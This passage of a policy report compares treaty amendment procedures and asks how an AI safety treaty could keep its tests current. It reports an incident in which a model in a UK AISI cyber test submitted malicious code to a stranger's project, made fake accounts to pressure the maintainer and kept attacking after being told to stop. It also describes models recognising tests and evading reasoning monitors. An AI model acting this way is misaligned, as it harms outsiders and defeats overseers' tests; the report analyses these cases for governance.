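| ICAO, fastest | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| IMO (SOLAS), typical | 6 | 18 | 11 | 19 | 12 | 66 |
| IMO (SOLAS), fastest | 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 1 | 29 |
| Montreal Protocol, typical | 6 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 51 |
| Montreal Protocol, fastest | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
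| Chemical Weapons Convention, typical | 6 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 6 | 38 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, fastest | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 17 |

The typical cases follow real updates as far as possible. The six months for noticing is an assumption in all four, and the other figures rest on the following:

- **ICAO:** ICAO puts the time from proposal to adoption at about two years, which the table splits into 18 months of drafting and six of consultation and voting. The other 17 months come from the recent amendment to Annex 19. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a shorter calendar, with adoption in March and application in November, which would cut the total to 38 months.
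- **IMO:** Adoption and the objection period follow the SOLAS amendments of May 2026. Drafting is assumed to take as long as at ICAO. The last 12 months reflect the new rules on pilot transfer, some of which apply only from a survey on or after 1 January 2029, a year after the rules enter into force, according to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*.
- **Montreal Protocol:** The model is the faster HCFC phase-out of 2007. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal* (2007) records that the parties relied on expert assessments, for which they must convene panels at least a year ahead, so drafting counts as 12 months. The United States proposed its version on 14 March 2007, according to U.S. Department of State, EPA and NOAA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*, just over six months before the meeting opened. The industry body EFCTC expected the result to enter into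 force before June 2008, and the first tighter limit applied in 2010. States cannot object to an adjustment, so the fourth part is only a wait.
- **Chemical Weapons Convention:** The dates are those of the joint proposal on Novichoks. Drafting runs from April 2018, when Guatemala raised the idea, to October. Adoption ends with the Executive Council's recommendation, because objections come after it. The final six months are an assumption.

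The fastest cases assume one month for noticing the need for an update, three for drafting it and one for changing national law and practice. For the other steps, they use the shortest period the treaty allows, or its default period if it sets no minimum. They also assume that ICAO's Council skips consultation and votes within a month, that the UN announces a Montreal adjustment on the day it is adopted, and that no party objects to the change in the chemical list.

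These fastest cases are theoretical. ICAO hurried its standard on routine aircraft tracking, but the standard still did not become applicable until four years and eight months after flight MH370 disappeared.

Missing a deadline can add years to the SOLAS figure. At least 18 months must pass between an amendment's adoption and the date it becomes binding, so one adopted in December 2026 cannot become binding by 1 January 2028. The IMO's four-year cycle would then delay it until 1 January 2032, unless the committee makes an exception.

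### How fast AI moved in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Before then, it rose by 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models set new records between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, one every 53 days on average.

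Progress then went above the trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and it scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, had projected about 168 for that week, with 174 at the top of its 90% prediction range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days and roughly matched the record. By then, OpenAI had released at least seven numbered versions of its main model in about 11 months, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

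Benchmarks may overstate what these models can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks, measure one danger more directly. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had failed every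 time.

The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's head, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The result has limits. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But these conditions do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors succeeded.

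The Zero Energy range is still a valid test of hacking ability after a model solves it, but evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of two strong models is better. Several benchmarks have reached the same point. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill.

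A treaty could still use such a test as a trigger, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model able to solve Zero Energy. That rule would keep working after every new model solved the test, but a rule that set stricter duties for higher scores would not, because all the new models would have the same score.

### The delays in model generations

A model generation here means a rise of seven points on Epoch's index, slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. At the current trend, that rise takes six months, so dividing each total by six gives the number of generations developers would release before companies had to follow the new rule.

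| Procedure | Typical case: generations | Typical case: new records | Fastest case: generations | Fastest case: new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 7.8 | 27 | 1.5 | 5 |
| IMO (SOLAS) | 11.0 | 38 | 4.8 | 17 |
| Montreal Protocol | 8.5 | 29 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 6.3 | 22 | 2.8 | 10 |

The typical figures are rough because they assume that a trend that has lasted about two years will continue for three to six more. If progress returned to 6 points a year, ICAO's typical update would take 3.4 generations instead of 7.8. That would still be slow, but a test might still be useful by the time the update was finished.

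The cyber ranges suggest a similar conclusion without relying on the index. About seven months passed between AISI's report in April and its November test of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a government had proposed a new cyber standard in April, ICAO's experts would typically still have been drafting it in November. Even ICAO's fastest case took nine months, so a standard moving at that pace would not have been finished by then.

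### Rules that age slowly

Many useful rules depend little on how the newest model works. A duty to report serious incidents, keep records or admit inspectors could last for decades, so a slow amendment procedure would do little harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention worked for more than 20 years without a change to its lists of chemicals, partly because of its general ban on chemical weapons.

This is a good reason to put such duties in the main text of an AI treaty. But an inspector still needs to know what counts as a safe result, and the tests that define this quickly go out of date.

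A test starts to become outdated when its drafters finish it, which may be long before it binds anyone. Its useful life under the treaty is the time it stays reliable after drafting, minus the time needed for adoption, the objection period, and national law and practice. In the fastest cases, those three steps take a total of 5 months at ICAO, 13 under both the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 25 under SOLAS. A test that stays reliable for 12 months would be useful for 7 months under ICAO's procedure, but would become unreliable before it applied under the other three.

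A test that is already obsolete when it takes effect can do more harm than having no test, because governments would rely on it to certify models.

### Drafting before anyone asks

Drafting can begin before a rule fails. If testing institutes always had the next version of a test ready, ICAO's typical delay would fall from 47 months to 29. Governments could also adopt a new version every year without waiting for proof that the old one had failed, which would remove most of the time spent noticing failures.

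Rules updated every year would still be out of date. Under the Montreal Protocol's shortest periods, each new version would be 13 months old when companies had to start using it and 25 months old when the next one replaced it. The test in use would always be roughly two to four AI generations behind.

Advance drafting also works only for problems researchers can foresee. They can prepare harder versions of a known test, as AISI did after April, but they cannot write a test for a kind of deception nobody has observed yet.

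### Applying an update provisionally

A treaty could remove the fourth part of the delay by making an update binding on the day of adoption and letting it lapse if enough states then objected. The delay in the Montreal Protocol's fastest case would fall from 17 months to 11, but in its typical case it would fall only from 51 months to 43, because the first tighter HCFC limit came so long after the adjustment took effect.

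The objection to provisional measures is that they bind a state before it can refuse them. Like treating silence as acceptance, this is easier to defend for a rule that replaces one test with another than for one that sets a fee or limits computing power. Some governments would also need new legislation before they could apply the rule, and a treaty clause cannot make their parliaments vote on it sooner.

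Voluntary early application, as at the IMO, avoids the problem of consent but helps least with developers who expect to fail the new test.

### Mistakes in a hurried standard

The best argument against speed is that a hurried standard can put an error into law. A faulty test might fail safe models, pass dangerous ones, or require equipment that does not exist. Correcting the error can take as long as adopting the standard did. At ICAO, even moving a published applicability date requires another amendment, as the United States has complained.

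Slow procedures make errors last longer. Suppose a careful procedure produces a serious mistake in 1 update out of 20 and takes 47 months to correct it, while a hurried procedure produces a serious mistake in 1 update out of 5 and takes 9 months to correct it. The expected time under a faulty rule is 2.4 months per update with the careful procedure (0.05 × 47) and 1.8 months with the hurried one (0.2 × 9), even though the hurried one produces four times as many mistakes.

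The result reverses if the hurried error rate rises above about 26%. It also assumes that all faulty rules do the same harm per month. But a test that wrongly passes a dangerous model could cause irreversible damage, whereas wrongly blocking a safe model costs money until someone corrects the test. Drafters should therefore be quicker to add a test than to remove one. If version 2 of the monitoring test might contain a mistake, developers could run both versions until experience showed that version 1 added nothing.

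A treaty that allows quick adoption should allow equally quick correction. Otherwise, errors would be as frequent as under the fast procedure and take as long to fix as under the slow one, which in this example means 9.4 months under a faulty rule per update.

### What a treaty clause cannot shorten

Each remedy shortens a different part of the delay.

| Remedy | Part it shortens | What it leaves |
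|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of incidents and failed tests | Noticing, once someone has seen the problem | The time before anyone sees it |
| Drafting the next version in advance | Drafting | Problems that nobody foresaw |
| Short notice, and votes between regular meetings | Adoption | Governments' need to study the text |
| Provisional application | Objection period | Time for parliaments, regulators and companies |
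| National laws that accept updates automatically | The legal half of national law and practice | Time to run the test and fix the model |

Discovering the need for an update is the hardest part to speed up. In 2011, the OPCW's scientific advisers could not confirm what Novichoks were, and a faster amendment procedure would not have helped them. An AI model that detects when it is being tested could similarly hide the fact that the test no longer works.

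With every remedy in place, countries in an AI treaty might need one month to notice that a test has failed, one to adopt a replacement and one to put it into national law and practice. If the replacement was ready, the total would be three months, or half a generation. If experts had to build it from scratch and took five months, as AISI did for Zero Energy, the total would be eight months. Having a replacement ready depends on how many skilled people are working on tests before the old one fails, so governments would have to pay for that work in advance. Neither total includes the time a developer needs to repair a model that fails the new test.

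## What an AI safety standard could require, and who could judge it

How often a treaty needs updating depends partly on what it requires developers to do. A rule that requires convincing evidence of safety needs fewer updates than one that requires a specific test, but somebody has to decide whether the evidence is convincing.

### Four kinds of requirement

A standard can require a developer to use a named technique, reach a measured result, follow a process or present a safety case. Many standards combine these requirements, as the new rules on automated driving do.

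| Requirement | AI example | What a regulator checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named technique | Use a second AI system to read the model's written reasoning and flag misconduct | Whether the developer uses the technique | Models change, or a better technique appears |
| Measured result | The model switches off its monitoring in no more than 1 of 1,000 test runs | The score | Models learn to recognise the test |
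| Process | Investigate every serious incident, and have a named manager approve each release | Records, staff and budgets | A company does all of this and still releases an unsafe model |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the model will not cause catastrophic harm in its intended use | Whether the argument holds | The reviewer misses a false claim |

### Goal-based standards for ships

The IMO has found a way to keep a rule's goal fixed while letting the methods change. The classification societies that certify ships used to set the rules for hull strength largely by themselves. In 2002 the Bahamas and Greece proposed that the IMO set the goals for those rules. In 2010 it adopted five-tier, goal-based construction standards for oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long, and made them binding through SOLAS.

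| Tier | For ships | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| I. Goals | A ship is safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life, if its owner operates and maintains it properly | A frontier model stays within the limits its developer sets and causes no severe harm in other countries |
| II. Functional requirements | Fifteen requirements, including a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions | The model does not switch off its monitoring, and the developer can always shut it down |
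| III. Verification | IMO auditors check whether each classification society's rules satisfy Tiers I and II | An expert body checks whether each testing institute's rules satisfy Tiers I and II |
| IV. Detailed rules | The societies' own rules, for example on the thickness of steel plates | The Monitoring Test, version 2 |
| V. Industry practice | Shipbuilders' quality systems and working standards | Developers' own methods for training and monitoring models |

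A classification society can improve its Tier IV rules without an amendment to SOLAS, though it must report the changes so that auditors can check them. In May 2016 the Maritime Safety Committee confirmed that the rules of 12 societies met the standards, which apply to ships ordered since July 2016. Setting up the system took almost 14 years, but updates within it can be much quicker. In an AI treaty with the same structure, version 2 of the monitoring test could replace version 1 as soon as the expert body had checked it, without a vote of the parties.

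Verification would be much harder for AI than for ships. Engineers can calculate how a steel plate will age, and a hull bends the same way whether or not a surveyor is on board. Nobody can yet calculate from test results how a model will behave in real use, and the model may behave differently during the tests than it does in use.

### Requiring a named technique

A treaty signed in 2025 might have required developers to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Such monitoring still works to some extent, but it may be becoming less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere increasingly worry that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.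 OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Newer tools examine activations, the numbers that a model computes as it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. But when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test and its output did not mention this.

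Anthropic published this tool in May 2026, so a treaty finished in April could not have named it. Naming it now would still be premature. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey described such tools as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

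A treaty can more safely require complete records of a model's reasoning and actions than a particular monitoring tool. A better tool may appear, but investigators would still need the records after an incident.

### Requiring a measured result

An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows why a test score can be hard to interpret. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating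 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the institute published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and gave the model up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 pieces. After the researchers added an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A test that only asked the model what it ought to do would have been badly misleading.

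The researchers then built 100 new simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models would behave similarly. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
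| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

(Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before the exercise ended, so its figure might otherwise have been higher.)

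GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if an attack were easier. The result for Opus 5.5 is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from 300 runs. Even if those runs were independent, seeing no attempts would rule out only attempt rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, which is ten times the limit in the earlier monitoring test.

A model's awareness that it is being tested makes these scores even harder to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified that purpose in 45% of its answers. Later Claude models raised the possibility much more often while they worked and attacked less. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos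 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting an alignment test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The two suspicions can distort a score in opposite directions, because a model may attack more readily than it would in real use if it thinks its victim is imaginary, but may behave better if it suspects an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated, and models sometimes mention being in a simulation even in ordinary use.

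An earlier case illustrates how far off a score can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under a treaty limit of 1 in 1,000, the model would have passed on its original score.

Measured limits work better for dangerous abilities than for alignment, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it has the ability. But even these limits leave room for judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused such a doubling, based on the company's internal measures and consistent results from external testing.

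### Requiring a process

Process rules are among those that go out of date slowly, because they concern the organisation more than the model. One such rule, in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers who manages risk inside a company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital policy department (DG CNECT), lists the four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

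The AISI incident shows both the value and the limits of such rules. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Ordinary security monitoring caught behaviour that nobody had designed a test for. But allowing internet access was standard practice in AISI's cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic. The institute was following that practice when the model attacked a real person, and has since changed it.

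### Requiring a safety case

A safety case lets a reviewer look for the weak point in a developer's argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to this format. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

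That weakness matters because a single mistake can undermine several claims at once. If an argument depends on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is about 66% (0.95⁸). A well-designed safety case avoids this by making some claims back up others, so that monitoring, for example, would catch a dangerous model that testing had missed. The backup helps much less if a model can deceive both the testers and the monitors. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of its other incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

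The quality of a safety case also depends on who reviews it and what they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a government could not rely on reviews if the developer could suppress unfavourable ones. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

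### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this duty into more detailed commitments on safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and those that do not may show compliance with the Act in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

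A company that signs the Code must:

- write, apply and update a framework for managing systemic risks
- identify and analyse those risks, and decide whether they are acceptable before it goes ahead
- protect the model against theft and misuse
- give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release
- report serious incidents

An appendix also requires independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code therefore combines a process with something close to a safety case. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation.

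The safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), recognises that companies will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond accepted best practice. This standard is stricter than a rule based on what most companies do, because a method can be state of the art before competitors adopt it. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could use equally advanced tests and reach different decisions about similar models.

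Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which took less than ten months and included contributions from about 1,000 participants. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate revisions, particularly as formal standards emerge. Between revisions, the meaning of "state of the art" changes with technology, as does the meaning of "best available techniques" in the OSPAR Convention.

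The European Commission's AI Office judges whether companies comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including those on cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The Commission can demand information or access to a model, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

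The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Critics have already complained that enforcement is too slow and has too few resources. Four months is too short to show how demanding the Office will be when it disagrees with a company about the state of the art.

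CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that the Code could shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard of practice. A treaty could borrow much of the Code's text, but the EU has one regulator that interprets the Code and one court that can overrule the regulator. If each party to a treaty judged its own developers, "state of the art" could mean something different in every country.

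### Progress on formal standards

European and international standards have moved more slowly than the Code. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two bodies missed that deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the legal requirements, partly because the standards were not ready. The EU has since postponed the rules for some of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for those built into regulated products until August 2028.

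An AI treaty could have the same problem if its main duty depended on an unfinished standard. Governments would have promised to require the standard, but any delay in drafting it would also delay the protection. The EU avoided this for the most capable models by letting companies rely on the Code until a harmonised standard appears.

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things, but the certificate does not cover whether a particular model is safe. The standard could support a treaty's process rules but could not replace the monitoring test.

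### Who could declare a method adequate

Four existing groups could contribute to a judgement that a method is good enough:

- **UN scientific panel:** The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country.
- **International AI Safety Report:** Governments commissioned this review of the evidence after an AI summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition, in January 2025, had contributions from 33 countries, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.
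- **Network of national institutes:** The United States promoted the creation of this network, whose members work together on tests of frontier models, as World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes. AISI is one of them.
- **Standards bodies:** These include ISO, the IEC, CEN and CENELEC.

| Group | Mandate | Independence | Expertise | Access to unreleased models |
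|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess research for governments without prescribing policy | Members act for themselves, but the General Assembly appoints them | Broad, across regions and subjects | No right of access |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise evidence without recommending policy | Writers control the content, and the UK supplies the secretariat | Strong on frontier AI | No right of access, so it relies mainly on published work |
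| National institutes | Test models and share methods, with no shared power to certify | Each answers to its own government | Strongest in practical testing, but uneven between countries | Some have it, usually by agreement with companies |
| Standards bodies | Write voluntary standards | National bodies vote, and companies supply many of the drafters | Strong on management and product testing | No right of access |

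None of these groups now has the authority to declare a method adequate for every country. The UN panel and the Safety Report could point out a problem that many studies have found, but neither can easily check whether a method works on an unreleased model.

The national institutes are in the best position to do that. UK AISI says it has priority access to top models. Its October study shows how much access a serious investigation needs, because the researchers used the full reasoning of all the models they analysed and called analysing it "crucial" to understanding the incident. A company that offered only a summary of that reasoning could have hidden the most useful evidence. A treaty would therefore have to turn voluntary access into a legal right.

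Even expert testers make mistakes. AISI is one of the most experienced, yet its test gave a model the chance to attack strangers. After the incident, AISI shared transcripts with Anthropic and METR so that others could check its analysis. A treaty should require institutes to allow the same kind of outside check when they approve a new testing method.

Independent experts are also hard to find because the field has few senior specialists. For example, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI and co-led the World Internet Conference report. That experience is useful, but bodies that rely on the same people may give similar advice. The problem is more serious when an expert's employer or government benefits from the decision, so an institute should not have the final word on a method that its own country's developers want to use.

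Political disagreement may matter more than any of these weaknesses. China was not among the ten founding members of the network of institutes. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference recommends a system centred on the UN, while the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Uuk describes a third possibility, an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which twenty other countries have signed and the EU supports. Such a body could be given the right of access that the existing groups lack, but it would learn little about unreleased American and Chinese models unless both governments cooperated.

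### If no adequate method exists

The evidence supports a serious objection to requiring adequate alignment. No known technique can reliably show that a highly capable model will behave safely, so a treaty has no adequate method to require. Scholefield and colleagues cite AISI's own warning that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If negotiators wrote the best existing method into the treaty anyway, governments would be officially endorsing an unreliable method, and people might trust the models that passed.

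A treaty could instead grant permission only once an adequate method exists, without specifying when that will be. Medicine regulation works this way. A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the rule makes sense even for a disease that has no effective treatment. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to prohibit development above an unacceptable level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

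Much of what a standard requires depends on whether governments must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti, whom the same review discusses, assumes that the burden of proof will fall on governments, and proposes tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

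Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models that developers submit are unsafe, and a test passes 95% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones. Then 760 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.6% chance of being unsafe. If later models can detect the test and 80% of the unsafe ones pass, that chance rises to about 17%, barely below the 20% before any testing. Passing then provides almost no evidence that a model is safe, so the developer must hold the model back if developers have to prove safety, but can release it if governments have to prove danger.

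Placing the burden on developers also shifts the harm of a slow update procedure onto them, provided that release depends on a method experts currently accept and that experts can withdraw their acceptance quickly. Companies would then have a strong reason to fund better methods and share evidence about them.

This approach could delay useful systems for years, including any that were safe, and it would put the experts under intense pressure to accept a weak method. Developers outside the treaty could continue without an accepted method. Negotiators could reduce the delays by applying the rule only to models whose abilities would make a failure catastrophic. But they would still have to define those abilities, and a model that can recognise a test may be able to hide them.

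## Update clauses in draft AI agreements, and a design that combines them

Negotiators writing an update clause for AI could draw on one existing AI convention and several stricter agreements that researchers have drafted or outlined. These texts differ most in who may change a technical rule and in what happens when the decision-makers cannot agree.

### Framework conventions and protocols

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius relies on general wording. Under Article 16, each party must require testing "where appropriate" before an AI system's first use and after significant changes, but governments choose the test. Wording this broad seldom goes out of date. To add a specific test, the parties would have to amend the convention or write a further agreement, which the preamble anticipates. Article 23 lets them meet to discuss amendments and recommend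 interpretations, but under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament could delay it for all of them.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas criticise the convention's exceptions for private actors, national security, defence and work done before a system is released. They propose a separate, global framework convention. States would first agree on aims and general duties, then add detail in treaties called protocols. Rival governments could sign the general part while still disagreeing about the rest, and each protocol could draw on better science.

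Protocols have often taken a long time. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol is the exception, entering into force about four months after the Vienna Convention on ozone. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid that sets specific duties wherever states already agree. It would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and let the parties' conference develop basic verification without waiting for a protocol.

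Governments required to negotiate by a deadline may still fail to agree or ratify. Protocols would suit a new subject, such as a first set of rules on AI and biological weapons, but would be far too slow for updating a test.

### Certified countries and a network of institutes

Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation, which would develop standards and certify the states that comply with them. Certified states would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the organisation tightened a standard, no parliament would need to ratify the change, but a government that ignored it could lose its certificate and its access to the AI markets of certified states.

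This resembles the US system for rating foreign aviation authorities, except that all certified states would apply the penalty together. Even a joint penalty would put much less pressure on the United States than on a country that needs foreign customers.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require independent audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes would set that threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development was paused.

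Such a number would need revising. The proposals in their review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want governments to review the threshold at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that it may need revising every couple of months. Giving this job to the institutes would make revisions faster and better informed. But the proposed provisions include no voting rule, so if the American and British institutes disagreed about an American model, it would be unclear whose finding counted.

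### Two versions of a treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed update clauses, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to catastrophe. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

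Another version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives different states the power to change the rules in its *Article III* and *Article XIV*.

| | Paper version | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Changes to definitions and methods | The technical body makes them, and either council member can veto them | The secretariat makes them with a majority of the council |
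| Emergency changes | The Director-General acts alone for 30 days, after which the whole council must approve | The same 30 days, after which a majority is enough if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus |
| Amendments to the main text | Consensus of the council | Acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days if the council recommends the change |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

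The website's council has a quorum of ten, so six votes could be enough to change a training threshold. The permanent members have no veto, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. In the paper version, only those two countries vote, and neither can be outvoted. Other parties may only recommend amendments, so the two governments could rewrite the treaty for every member. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately consisting of the U.S. and China". Small states that already complain of having no chance to comment on AI rules would have good reason to object.

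The website's 90-day rule resembles the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention but lacks the later vote that can overcome an objection, so one rejection seems to be enough to stop an amendment. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its text as illustrative and acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

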